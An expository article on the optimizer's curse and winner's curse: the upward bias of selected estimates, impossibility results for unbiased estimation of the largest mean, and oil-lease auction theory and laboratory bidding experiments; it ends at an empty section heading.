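# The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse: why the best-looking option is overestimated

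## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

When people choose an option because it has the highest estimate, it tends to turn out worse than that estimate. This is called the optimizer's curse. For example, a company might score ten projects and fund the highest-scoring one, or an engineer might train twenty versions of a model and keep the one with the best test result. In both cases the winning score is too high on average, even if nobody exaggerated or miscalculated and each score is unbiased on its own.

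Economists call a closely related effect the winner's curse. The bidder who wins an auction tends to be one who has overestimated the prize. Statisticians use the phrase more loosely, for the overestimation of any result singled out because it was large. The name "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, which helps organisations compare courses of action by putting numbers on them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) argued that people who take value estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment on average, and that decision analysts had not properly appreciated this.

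An option is any one of the things being compared, and its true value is a fixed but unknown number. Smith and Winkler, in passages reprinted in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, describe the true value as what an analyst would find with unlimited time and money, and contrast it with the estimate from, say, a $50,000 consulting study. The error is the estimate minus the true value. An estimate is conditionally unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions of the study, whatever the true values are. Everything below assumes conditionally unbiased estimates, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even when each one meets this condition.

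### The proof

Write v(i) for the true value of option i and x(i) for its estimate. Let b be the option that is truly best and c the one with the highest estimate, which may or may not be the same option. Then:

- x(c) ≥ x(b), because no option has a higher estimate than c;
- the average of x(b) is v(b), because the estimate of b is unbiased.

So the average of x(c) is at least v(b), the largest true value. Since c cannot be worth more than b, the average of x(c) is also at least the average true value of the option chosen. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the first inequality from Jensen's inequality instead. The maximum is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the averages.

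The argument holds even if some options have larger errors than others, the errors depend on one another, or they don't follow a bell curve. Every option's estimate can be unbiased while the chosen option's estimate is biased, because the choice is made after the errors have occurred. Over many repetitions, a given option's errors average zero, but they tend to be positive when that option wins and negative when it loses. Someone who looks only at winners therefore sees only the errors that tend to be positive.

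Van Hasselt (2013) states in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that the highest estimate is an unbiased estimate of the largest true value exactly when every truly best option comes out highest with probability one. This condition holds if errors never exceed one unit in either direction and the best option's true value is more than two units above the rest. If two options tie for best, their estimates would always have to be identical, so any independent noise creates a bias. Normal errors are unbounded, so they always create some bias, though a wide enough lead makes it negligible.

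### How large the excess is

The standard example has options of equal true value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. With two options, the higher estimate equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average has an expected error of zero and the expected distance is 2/√π, so the higher estimate is too high by 1/√π, or 0.56, on average. Smith and Winkler give 0.85 for three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. These figures are multiples of the standard deviation, so if each project estimate has a standard error of 2 million euros, the highest of the estimates for ten equally good projects will be about 3.1 million euros too high on average.

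The highest of several estimates is below a given level only if all of them are. For n independent estimates with the same distribution, the chance of this is the chance for a single estimate raised to the power n. If the options are equally good and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest estimate has a one in four chance of not being too high with two options, and a one in 1,024 chance with ten.

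The expected excess grows with the number of options, n, but more and more slowly. For independent standard normal errors, it grows like √(2 ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. To derive this as an upper bound, let M be the largest of the n errors and t any positive number. By Jensen's inequality, e^(t·E[M]) is at most the average of e^(tM), which is at most the sum of the averages of e^(t·error) over all the options, n·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n). This bound is rather loose for short lists. It is 2.15 for ten options and 3.72 for a thousand, while the actual expected excess roughly doubles from 1.54 to 3.24.

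That slow growth depends on large errors being rare. The blog post *Means of maximums* (2017) gives similar bounds for different assumptions about the errors. If the errors are known only to have a finite variance, the expected maximum may grow as fast as √n. If they have a finite fourth moment, it can grow no faster than the fourth root of n. The bound falls to the order of √(ln n) only if the tails are as light as the normal distribution's. Someone comparing rough guesses, a few of which may be wildly wrong, should therefore not assume that the expected maximum grows that slowly.

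A longer list often also makes each estimate noisier, because the options share a fixed amount of data. Van Hasselt simulated 100,000 visitors to a website, divided equally among advertisements that all had a true click rate of 50%. With a thousand advertisements, the highest observed rate overstated the true one by more than 15 percentage points. The normal approximation gives a similar result. Each advertisement gets 100 views, so its observed rate has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest of a thousand normal estimates is on average 3.24 standard deviations too high, or about 16 points. With ten advertisements and the same traffic, the excess would be under one point.

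If errors have a hard limit, the expected excess does too. Suppose the errors are independent and uniform on [−e, e], so every value in that range is equally likely. The highest of n draws is, on average, n/(n+1) of the way up the range, so with equal true values the expected excess is −e + 2e·n/(n+1) = e(n−1)/(n+1). This is e/3 for two options, e/2 for three and 9e/11 for ten, and it never exceeds e. The formula appears mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how much each possible action is worth. The appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) covers the case e = 1. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) multiplies the expression by the discount factor for future rewards to get an upper bound on overestimation, which is reached when all actions are worth the same.

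Equal true values also produce the largest overestimate when errors are normal, and the reason applies to other error distributions too. If several options are tied and the true value of one is lowered, its estimates all fall by the same amount. The highest estimate then falls or stays the same, while the highest true value doesn't change. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, likewise note that the bias is particularly large when the true means are close together.

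If one knows nothing about the errors except their variances, there is still a limit. Waltz and Okhrin, like van Hasselt, credit it to a 1985 paper by Terje Aven:

excess over the largest true value ≤ √( (n−1)/n × the sum of the n error variances ).

The bound follows in three steps. First, the highest estimate can exceed the largest true value by at most the largest error. Second, subtracting the average error from each of the n errors gives deviations that sum to zero, and none of these can exceed √((n−1)/n) times the square root of the sum of their squares. Third, taking expectations removes the average error, whose expected value is zero, and leaves the bound.

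With equal variances the bound becomes σ√(n−1), or three standard deviations for ten options, about twice the figure for normal errors. Van Hasselt describes it as tight for independent, identically distributed estimates, which is too strong, because an older bound for independent errors from a common distribution, σ(n−1)/√(2n−1), is about 2.06σ for ten options. *Tight Bounds On Expected Order Statistics* (Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo, 2004) does not assume independence, and it gives a case with negatively correlated errors that reaches the larger bound. In that case, one option, picked at random, is estimated 3σ too high and the other nine are estimated σ/3 too low.

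### Errors that options share

Real estimates rarely have independent errors. Smith and Winkler mention several plans for the same oil field that all rely on one estimate of how much oil it holds. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good. This shared error raises or lowers the estimated values of all the plans together, so it doesn't affect which plan ranks highest. Choosing the highest-ranked plan therefore doesn't favour overestimates of the oil, and the shared error averages to zero over many decisions.

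They illustrate this with two options of equal true value. Each estimate is too high or too low by the same fixed amount, with equal chances. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate is overestimated by half the fixed amount on average (0.75 minus 0.25). If the two errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the bias averages zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is too high every time, and the bias is the full amount.

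If the errors are normal with equal variances and the same correlation ρ ≥ 0 between every pair, each error is the sum of a part common to all the options and a part specific to one option. Only the specific part contributes to the expected excess, which is √(1−ρ) times its value for independent errors. For three equally good options, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the expected excess from 0.85 to 0.60 standard deviations. The correlation doesn't make the individual estimates more accurate. If the company badly misjudges the amount of oil in place, its estimate for whichever plan it picks will still be badly wrong, but in an unpredictable direction.

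### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

With equal true values, it makes no difference whether one compares the winning estimate with the best option or with the chosen one. Once true values differ, there are three separate things to measure:

- Maximization bias is the expected highest estimate minus the largest true value, the average of x(c) − v(b).
- The optimizer's curse, or expected disappointment, is the expected estimate of the chosen option minus that same option's true value, the average of x(c) − v(c).
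- Regret is the largest true value minus the true value of the chosen option, v(b) − v(c), here also averaged over repetitions.

Adding and subtracting v(b) connects them:

x(c) − v(c) = [x(c) − v(b)] + [v(b) − v(c)].

So the optimizer's curse is maximization bias plus regret. Since regret is never negative, the curse is always at least as large as the maximization bias. Berman and colleagues, who study marketing experiments, derive the same identity under other names: they call maximization bias the "global" winner's curse and the optimizer's curse the "selective" one. (Usage varies elsewhere too; Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for what is here disappointment.)

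Which quantity matters depends on what a person wants to know. A manager who has to forecast next year's revenue from the version that won a test cares about the optimizer's curse. Someone who wants to know how good the best available version is, even if it didn't win the test, cares about maximization bias. Regret is the value lost by not picking the best option, and it depends only on which option someone picked, regardless of the error in its estimate.

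In 2006, Smith and Winkler published a table of expected disappointment for three options with true values −D, 0 and D and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. They wanted to show that disappointment falls as the options move apart. After Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out a problem, they replaced the disappointment column in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), citing an error in their simulation model. The correction changed the expected disappointment at D = 1 from 0.22 to 0.54.

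They did not say what the error was, but the numbers allow a guess. For this set-up all three quantities have exact formulas. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z:

- optimizer's curse = (e^(−D²/4) + ½·e^(−D²)) / √π
- regret = D·[2 − Φ(D/√2) − Φ(D√2)]

and maximization bias is the difference between them. At D = 1 the curse is 0.543 and regret 0.318, which leaves a maximization bias of 0.225. The first three columns of figures below come from these formulas, the last three from the correction.

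| D | Maximization bias | Regret | Optimizer's curse | Disappointment, first printing | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
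| 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The first-printed column agrees with the maximization bias to within 0.01 in all sixteen rows of the original table. The simulation apparently subtracted D, the value of the best option, when it should have subtracted the value of the chosen option. This is an inference from the arithmetic; Smith and Winkler say only that there was an error in the model. Disappointment does fall with distance, as they claimed, but much more slowly than they first thought. At D = 2, where the choice is right 92% of the time, the correct figure is four times the printed one.

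Unlike the other two quantities, regret rises and then falls as D increases. It is zero at D = 0, where no choice can be wrong, and peaks at about a third of a standard deviation around D = 0.8. From there on, it makes up more than half of the total disappointment. By D = 3 regret is small again because wrong choices, though they lose more, are rare.

### A wrong valuation is not always a wrong choice

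Picking the highest estimate is a good rule in the simplest setting. Suppose the estimates are equally noisy, with independent normal errors, and the decision-maker has to take one of the options. Suppose also that the options are exchangeable, which means that before the estimates arrive there is no reason to expect more of one than of another. Then the option with the highest estimate also has the highest expected true value given the data. A sensible correction pulls all the estimates towards the middle without changing their order. There will still be regret, but no other rule using the same estimates would have less of it on average. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) likewise attributes the curse to the over-optimistic value that a naive analyst attaches to the optimizer's decisions, not to the decisions themselves.

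The example in that post is a decision tree in which chance first determines which of many situations arises, and the decision-maker then picks the better-looking of two actions. An analyst values the whole tree by averaging the winning estimates over all the situations. This averaging does not remove the error, because the winning estimate in each situation tends to be too high. If the two actions are equally good in every situation and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the tree's value is overestimated by 0.56 on average, whether there are ten situations or ten thousand.

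All three conditions matter. If some estimates are noisier than others, a mediocre option with a large error can rank above a good, carefully measured one, and the ranking itself needs correcting. It also needs correcting when the options are not exchangeable, because prior knowledge should then count against a surprising score. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which adjusts each estimate towards a prior expectation, is meant for these cases too.

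The bias perhaps most often affects a decision when the options are compared with an outside alternative. Suppose a company can fund one of three projects or keep its money, which is worth 0.5 for certain. All three projects are truly worth 0, and each is estimated with a standard deviation of 1. At least one project will look better than 0.5 about 67% of the time, and a company that believes its estimates will then give up 0.5 for a project worth 0. With ten such projects, this will happen about 97.5% of the time.

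## The proof that no unbiased estimate of the largest mean exists, from 1968

The maximum estimator (the highest sample mean, used as an estimate of the largest true mean) is too high on average by an amount that depends on the unknown gap between the true means, so we can't simply subtract the bias. With two options and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the bias is 0.56 when the true means are equal, 0.20 when they are 1 apart, and 0.05 when they are 2 apart. Subtracting 0.56 every time would correct too much whenever the means differ. A formula could estimate the gap from the data and adjust the correction, but no formula removes the bias for every possible pair of means.

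### Two coins

The proof is easiest with coins. Someone tosses two coins n times each and wants to estimate the larger of their unknown probabilities of heads, max(p1, p2). An estimator is any rule that assigns a number to each possible record of the tosses. A record with j heads from the first coin and k from the second has probability

p1^j · (1−p1)^(n−j) · p2^k · (1−p2)^(n−k).

The estimator's expectation is the sum, over all records, of the assigned number times this probability. The sum has finitely many terms, so it is a polynomial in p1 and p2.

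The maximum is not a polynomial. If p2 is held at 1/2 while p1 rises from 0 to 1, the larger probability stays at 1/2 until p1 reaches 1/2 and then climbs. A polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so no estimator's expectation, which is a polynomial, can equal the maximum for every p1. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems* (Somekh-Baruch, Leshem and Saligrama, 2016) gives a similar textbook argument that the odds p/(1−p) of a single coin have no unbiased estimator, because they are not a polynomial either.

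One toss of each of two coins is enough to show the contradiction. Suppose an unbiased rule exists for estimating the larger of the two probabilities of heads. If neither coin ever lands heads, the result is always two tails, so the estimate for two tails must be 0. If both coins always land heads, the estimate for two heads must be 1. If one coin always lands heads and the other never does, the larger probability is still 1, so the estimate for one head and one tail must also be 1, whichever coin lands heads. These cases determine the estimate for every possible result, but for two fair coins the average estimate is then 3/4, while the larger probability is 1/2.

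The argument also covers designs in which the choice of which coin to toss next depends on earlier results, as long as the total number of tosses has an upper limit. Without a limit, the sum can have infinitely many terms, so it may not be a polynomial.

### Normal errors

Normal estimates can take infinitely many values, so here smoothness does the work that polynomials did for coins. Let T(x1, x2) be any estimator, and let φ be the bell curve of the errors. Its expectation is the integral of

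T(x1, x2) · φ(x1 − v1) · φ(x2 − v2)

over all x1 and x2. The true means v1 and v2 appear only inside the bell curves, which have derivatives of every order. So the expectation, if it exists for all means, has derivatives of every order too. But max(v1, v2) has a kink at ties. With v2 fixed at 0, its slope is 0 while v1 is negative and 1 once v1 is positive.

Van Hasselt summarises the argument as one about estimators that depend smoothly on the sample values, but the proof doesn't require this smoothness. However discontinuous T is, its average over normal noise is a smooth function of the true means.

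Other kinds of noise smooth less, and an unbiased estimate can then exist. Suppose a single option competes with a certain payoff of 0, and its estimate x is uniformly distributed within 1 of its true value. One rule answers 0 if x is at most 1, 2 if x is between 1 and 3, 4 if x is between 3 and 5, and so on. This rule is exactly unbiased for the larger of the true value and 0. If the true value is 0.4, for instance, x exceeds 1 with probability 0.2, and the answers average 0.4. The sharp edges of the uniform distribution give the average answer its kink at a true value of 0. The method fails when both options have unknown values.

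Van Hasselt credits Saul Blumenthal and Arthur Cohen with the result for two normal distributions. He credits a 1985 paper by Dhariyal and colleagues with extending it to any number of options and to many other distributions. The smaller of two means has no unbiased estimator either. If it did, subtracting that estimate from an unbiased estimate of the sum of the two means, which does exist, would give an unbiased estimate of the larger.

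Blumenthal and Cohen (1968), in *Estimation of the Larger of the Two Normal Means*, compared the bias and mean squared error of five kinds of estimator:

- the larger sample mean;
- the posterior mean of the larger true mean, under a prior that treats all pairs of means as equally likely;
- similar posterior means under priors that combine uniform and normal distributions;
- a hybrid, which reports the average of the two sample means when they are close and the larger one otherwise;
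- a maximum-likelihood estimator.

Two of these corrections can make the bias worse. The flat prior raises the bias at a tie from 0.56 to 0.80 standard errors, because it uses the observed means as central guesses and then adds a second allowance for noise. The hybrid lowers the bias at a tie to 0.21 if it averages the sample means whenever they lie within 2 standard errors of each other. But when the true means are 2 standard errors apart, the hybrid is too low by 0.22 on average, while the larger sample mean is too high by only 0.05.

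Somekh-Baruch and colleagues prove a broader result with a different argument. Suppose the true value and its estimates must both lie in some range. If the true value is at an end of the range, the estimates can average to it only if they all equal it. When the noise allows the same data to arise under every true value, an unbiased estimator must always return that endpoint, which is wrong for every other true value. So an estimator of the gap between the two means cannot be unbiased if it never returns a negative number. This proof requires the estimates to stay within the range, while the proofs for coins and normal errors hold even if an estimator may return any number.

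### Estimating the mean of the chosen option

The true mean of the chosen option is a different target from the largest mean. It varies from one repetition to the next because different data lead to different choices. An estimator is unbiased for it if the estimate and the chosen option's true mean have the same average across repetitions.

For two options with true means v1 and v2, a gap of d = v1 − v2, and normal errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen option's true mean averages v2 + d·Φ(d/√2). This function is smooth, so the kink argument doesn't apply. But J. Putter and D. Rubinstein showed in 1968 that this target has no unbiased estimator for normal data either. In *Estimation after Parameter Selection* (2015), Routtenberg and Tong name them and Sarkadi as the first to work on the problem.

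In this case the size of the optimizer's curse is e^(−d²/4)/√π, which as a function of d is a bell curve with a width (standard deviation) of √2. To cancel it, an unbiased estimate would need a correction that depends on the observed gap and whose average is exactly this curve. But the observed gap has an error with a standard deviation of √2, and averaging over that error widens any bump, turning a bell curve of width w into one of width √(w² + 2). For the result to have width √2, w would have to be zero, so the correction would have to be infinitely high at exact ties and zero everywhere else, which is impossible for an ordinary function.

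A narrow bump gets close, at a cost. Consider the estimator

max(x1, x2) − (2/(w√(2π))) · e^(−(x1−x2)²/(2w²)).

The table gives its bias and variance when the two options are tied, so the chosen mean is also the largest mean.

| Width of the correction, w | Bias at a tie | Variance at a tie |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
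| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 33 |

With w = 0.1, the rule subtracts 8 when the estimates are identical and almost nothing when they differ by more than 0.4. These rare, huge corrections make the estimate right on average but less reliable in any single case. Doss and Sethuraman (1989) proved in *The Price of Bias Reduction when there is no Unbiased Estimate* that this is unavoidable. If a quantity has no unbiased estimator, any sequence of estimators whose biases tend to zero has variances that tend to infinity.

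Jeyaratnam and Panchapakesan (1983), in *An Estimation Problem Relating to Subset Selection for Normal Populations*, use the same tension to prove that no unbiased estimator with finite variance exists. They suppose a little extra data about the gap is available. Exactly one unbiased estimator then exists, and its variance grows without limit as the amount of extra data shrinks to zero. An unbiased estimator that needed no extra data would have to have at least this much variance, however little extra data there was, so its variance cannot be finite.

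An unbiased estimate can also be impossible when no options are ranked. *Bayesian methods to overcome the winner's curse in genetic studies* (2009) proves that no unbiased estimator exists for a single normal mean when researchers report the estimate only if it passes a significance threshold. *Compound Selection Decisions* (2025) encounters the same problem when estimating the value of a rule that accepts every option above a cutoff.

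Some other distributions do allow an unbiased estimate of the chosen mean, and Routtenberg and Tong point to the "U-V" method of the statistician Herbert Robbins for such cases. One example is counts of rare events, which follow a Poisson distribution. The estimate is the higher count if that option would still win with one event fewer, and zero otherwise. This rule is exactly unbiased because, for a Poisson count X with mean λ, the average of λ·f(X) equals the average of X·f(X−1) for any bounded function f. But its estimates can be strange, since counts of 30 and 30 give zero while counts of 32 and 30 give 32.

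### A second stage of fresh data

For normal data, measuring the chosen option again makes an unbiased estimate of its mean possible. Cohen and Sackrowitz (1989), in *Two stage conditionally unbiased estimators of the selected mean*, proposed taking a second sample from the chosen option alone. The choice is made before the new data are collected, so it cannot favour positive errors in them, and the new sample mean is unbiased whichever option was chosen. *Low-Complexity Methods for Estimation After Parameter Selection* (2019) gives a short proof that this works for any first-stage selection rule.

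Using only the second sample wastes what the first one revealed about the winner. Cohen and Sackrowitz therefore derived the estimator with the smallest variance among all those that are unbiased given the first-stage ranking. It is the average second-stage result that one would expect, given the winner's pooled mean and the first-stage means of the losers. With two options and a standard error of 1 in each study, write z for the winner's pooled mean, l for the loser's mean and u for √2·(z − l). The estimate is then

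z − φ(u) / (√2·Φ(u)).

Suppose two projects score 3 and 2, and a second study of the winner gives 2. The pooled mean is 2.5, which still includes some of the luck in the winner's first score. The formula lowers this to 2.21. If the loser had scored far below 2, the correction would be close to zero, since luck would hardly have affected the choice.

*Estimation of the Selected Treatment Mean in Two-Stage Drop-the-Losers Design* (2022) shows that a later version of this unbiased estimator, for two treatments in a clinical trial, is inadmissible, meaning that another estimator never has a higher expected loss and sometimes has a lower one. A second sample from the winner estimates the winner's mean, so it still underestimates the largest mean on average by the regret.

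### Large samples do not remove the problem

More data reduces both the bias and the standard error. When two options have exactly equal means, the maximum estimator has an upward bias of 0.56 standard errors, whether each option has a hundred observations or a million. If the means differ, the bias eventually becomes negligible even relative to the standard error, but how much data this takes depends on the unknown gap between them.

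Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals*, proved that no other estimator avoids this problem. In their local analysis, the gap between the means shrinks in proportion to the standard error as the sample grows, so the options remain hard to tell apart. If the target is not differentiable in the parameters of the data distribution, no sequence of estimators is unbiased in the limit for all such gaps. Intuitively, a large sample viewed at this scale behaves like a single normal observation of each mean, and the largest mean still has a kink where the means are equal.

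They also rule out median-unbiased estimators of such a target, which would be too high exactly as often as too low. For two normal means this has a short proof. Suppose T is at or below the largest mean with probability 1/2, whatever the means are. Fix the first mean at v. Then T ≤ v has probability 1/2 for every second mean up to v, and because this probability is an analytic function of the second mean, it must be 1/2 for larger second means as well. Now let the second mean be w, which is greater than v. T is at or below v with probability 1/2, and at or below w with probability 1/2, so it never falls between them. This holds for every v and w, which leaves no number that T could be. (Median-unbiased estimates do exist for the mean of the chosen option.)

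It is still possible to put an upper confidence bound on the largest mean. If the errors are normal with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate plus 1.645 is at or above the largest mean at least 95% of the time. This holds because the best option's own estimate plus 1.645 is at or above that mean 95% of the time, and the highest estimate is at least as large as the best option's.

The conflict between bias and variance also affects practical decisions. Berman and colleagues consider a company that tests a new version of a product against a well-tuned existing one. Even if correcting the winner's estimate makes it right on average, the correction may add so much variance that the company can no longer tell with confidence whether switching is worthwhile.

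### What remains possible

These results exclude a bias of exactly zero for every set of means. They don't exclude a small one. With two tosses of each coin, the maximum estimator is too high by 3/16 when both coins are fair. Since |d| is never more than 1/8 away from d² + 1/8 for d between −1 and 1, one can aim instead at

(p1 + p2)/2 + (p1 − p2)²/2 + 1/16.

This is a polynomial that two tosses of each coin can estimate without bias, and it is always within 1/16 of the larger probability.

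Researchers can also choose the direction of the bias. The highest estimate is never too low on average, and a double estimator, which picks the option using one half of the data and estimates its value using the other half, is never too high on average. Van Hasselt points out that the direction can matter more than the size. When a researcher tunes an algorithm, an improvement over the baseline is more believable if it appears in an estimate that is biased downward than if it appears in the best test result, which is biased upward.

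Finally, one can require that an estimate's errors average zero over a prior distribution of true means, instead of for each set of means separately. The posterior mean of the largest true mean meets this requirement whenever the prior is right. Suppose two true means are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the measurement errors also have a standard deviation of 1. If both true means are 0, the posterior mean is too high by 0.49 on average. If they are 1.5 and −1.5, it is too low by 0.68 on average. Over all the pairs that the prior generates, the estimate's errors cancel exactly, but they may not cancel if the prior is wrong.

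## Oil-lease auctions and the winner's curse, from 1971

In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company bid for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico and won almost every tract it wanted. It had bid too much, and the purchases strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who later took over the company's research on bidding, described the next sale to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. Before that sale, the researchers recommended bidding below the estimated value. But the geologists and geophysicists had each lowered their own figures, unaware that others were doing the same, and the bids were so low that Atlantic bought nothing.

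In "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations" (1971), Capen, Clapp and Campbell of Atlantic Richfield (formerly Atlantic) wrote that since 1950 the Gulf had paid the industry "something less than the local credit union". They argued that this was because a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued. Oren and Williams's *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported this claim with a formal model under more general conditions.

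According to Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988), the engineers also reported that the highest serious bid for a tract was often 5 to 10 times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids added up to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts. Thaler notes that this doesn't prove that anyone bid irrationally. Careful bidders could also make very different bids if their estimates differed widely.

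Their remedy was to bid about 30% of the estimated value, adjusted for competition and uncertainty. They calculated such figures by simulating each sale 20,000 times. They assumed that estimates followed a lognormal distribution, in which errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it, so the discount is a percentage and not a fixed sum. Capen recalled that many managers disliked the method because lower bids win fewer leases, and the results of a sale may not be known for five to ten years. The company still let him publish it. Its research vice-president called publication "legalized collusion", since all the oil companies would gain if they all bid less.

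### A worked example

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but bidders estimate that value differently. Oil leases come close to this, since a tract holds the same oil whoever drills it. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003) explain in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* that several companies often shared the cost of a seismic survey but interpreted the data differently. The government then sold each tract in a first-price sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

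Suppose a lease is worth V, and each of n bidders has an independent estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere within e of V. Suppose also that V could lie anywhere in a wide range, so a bidder can't tell from an estimate whether it is too high or too low. If everyone bids by the same rule, the highest estimate wins. It is too high by e(n−1)/(n+1) on average, by the earlier formula for uniform errors, which is e/3 with two bidders and 9e/11 with ten. If e is $11 million, these averages are about $3.7 million and $9 million.

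If all the bidders subtract exactly this amount, the winner breaks even on average. To find the most profitable discount, suppose the rivals all bid k below their estimates, where k is at most e, and one bidder chooses its own discount, d. This bidder's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between V − e − d and V + e − d. Reducing d a little moves the whole range up, which removes a few bids at the bottom and adds equally many at the top.

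If d is at least k, the bids at the bottom never win, so a bidder loses nothing by giving them up. The new bids at the top sometimes win, at a price near V + e − d, which is below V if d is greater than e and above V if d is less than e. A bidder therefore gains by reducing the discount to e, but no further. If d is already below k, reducing it is even worse, because the bids lost at the bottom could have won at a profit. When every bidder uses a discount of e, no bidder can gain by changing their own discount, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

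In this equilibrium no bid exceeds the true value, and the winner's average profit is e − e(n−1)/(n+1), or 2e/(n+1). *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) gives the formula for when V has known limits. This formula adds a small amount to the bid when the estimate is near the lower limit, and almost nothing elsewhere.

They credit Robert Wilson with the first equilibrium solution for first-price common-value auctions, in 1977, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber with important generalisations in 1982. Wilson also showed that the highest bid approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows. In the example, the winner's profit shrinks from 2e/3 with two bidders to 2e/11 with ten.

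### Why more rivals can call for lower bids

In a first-price auction, extra rivals make it harder to win, which is a reason to bid more, but they also mean that a winning estimate is probably further above the true value, which is a reason to bid less. With uniform errors the two effects cancel, and the discount is e for any number of bidders. With normal errors of standard deviation σ, and again a wide range of possible values, they don't cancel, and the equilibrium discount is the average of the highest error's square divided by the average of the highest error.

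| Bidders | Winner's overestimate, uniform errors | Discount, uniform errors | Winner's overestimate, normal errors | Discount, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33e | e | 0.56σ | 1.77σ |
| 3 | 0.50e | e | 0.85σ | 1.51σ |
| 4 | 0.60e | e | 1.03σ | 1.51σ |
| 10 | 0.82e | e | 1.54σ | 1.76σ |
| 100 | 0.98e | e | 2.51σ | 2.58σ |

With normally distributed errors, adding a third bidder makes everyone bid more, but going from four bidders to a hundred makes everyone bid less. Mead, Moesidjord and Sorensen (1986), in *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions*, summarise the theory as saying that each bidder should bid less when it expects more competitors, although the highest bid still rises. The table shows that more competitors don't always call for a lower bid.

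The discount is clearer in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A small change in a bid affects the outcome only when the bid is level with the highest rival bid, so each bidder should bid what the lease would be worth if its own estimate were tied for highest. With n bidders and errors spread uniformly between −e and e, an estimate tied for highest is too high by e(n−2)/n on average, so the discount is zero with two bidders, e/2 with four and 0.8e with ten.

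### Laboratory bidders

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to 419 business students at Boston University. Each jar was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. They bid in 48 first-price auctions and were told that their groups had between 4 and 26 bidders. Their average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, which was $2.01 more than the jar was worth.

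The students barely changed their bids in response to the number of rivals, so the average winning bid rose by about 18 cents with each extra bidder. But a few extremely high bids strongly affected these averages. The students also received no feedback between auctions, and they might have learned to bid less if they had seen their losses.

Kagel and Levin's experiments gave bidders that chance. Each bidder started with some cash, received an estimate with uniform errors of known size, and saw the true value and all the bids after every auction. The set-up was essentially the worked example above, so the researchers could calculate the equilibrium profit. In the first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. About 59% of all bids, and 82% of the highest bids in each auction, exceeded the item's expected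 value to a bidder with the highest estimate. Forty percent of the participants went bankrupt.

Bidders who had already taken part in at least one such experiment did better, but only when they had few rivals. In groups of three or four they made $4.32 per auction, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven they lost $0.54, when they could have made $4.82. They bid more aggressively in the larger groups, although equilibrium bids were slightly lower there. Kagel and Levin conclude that the bidders had learned what worked in small groups, but not the general principle.

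Hansen and Lott objected that people who can't lose more than their starting cash have good reason to gamble. Kagel and Levin replied that almost all the bidders had enough cash to make overbidding unprofitable. Limited losses should also lead to more aggressive bidding when there are fewer rivals, but the experiments found the opposite. When Lind and Plott made participants work off any remaining losses at the going wage, the curse persisted.

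Another test was to announce the lowest estimate before bidding. In equilibrium this raises the average price, because bidders who had discounted heavily learn that the item is probably worth more than they feared. But in groups of six or seven, it lowered the seller's revenue by $1.79 per auction instead of raising it by the predicted $1.78. The announcement apparently made the most optimistic bidders realise that they had overestimated the item.

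Managers from construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, did no better than students in a similar experiment. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that work in their own industry but not in the laboratory. Bidders who took part in several laboratory sessions eventually learned to avoid most losses, but they still earned well below the equilibrium profit.

### Recent work, including language-model bidders

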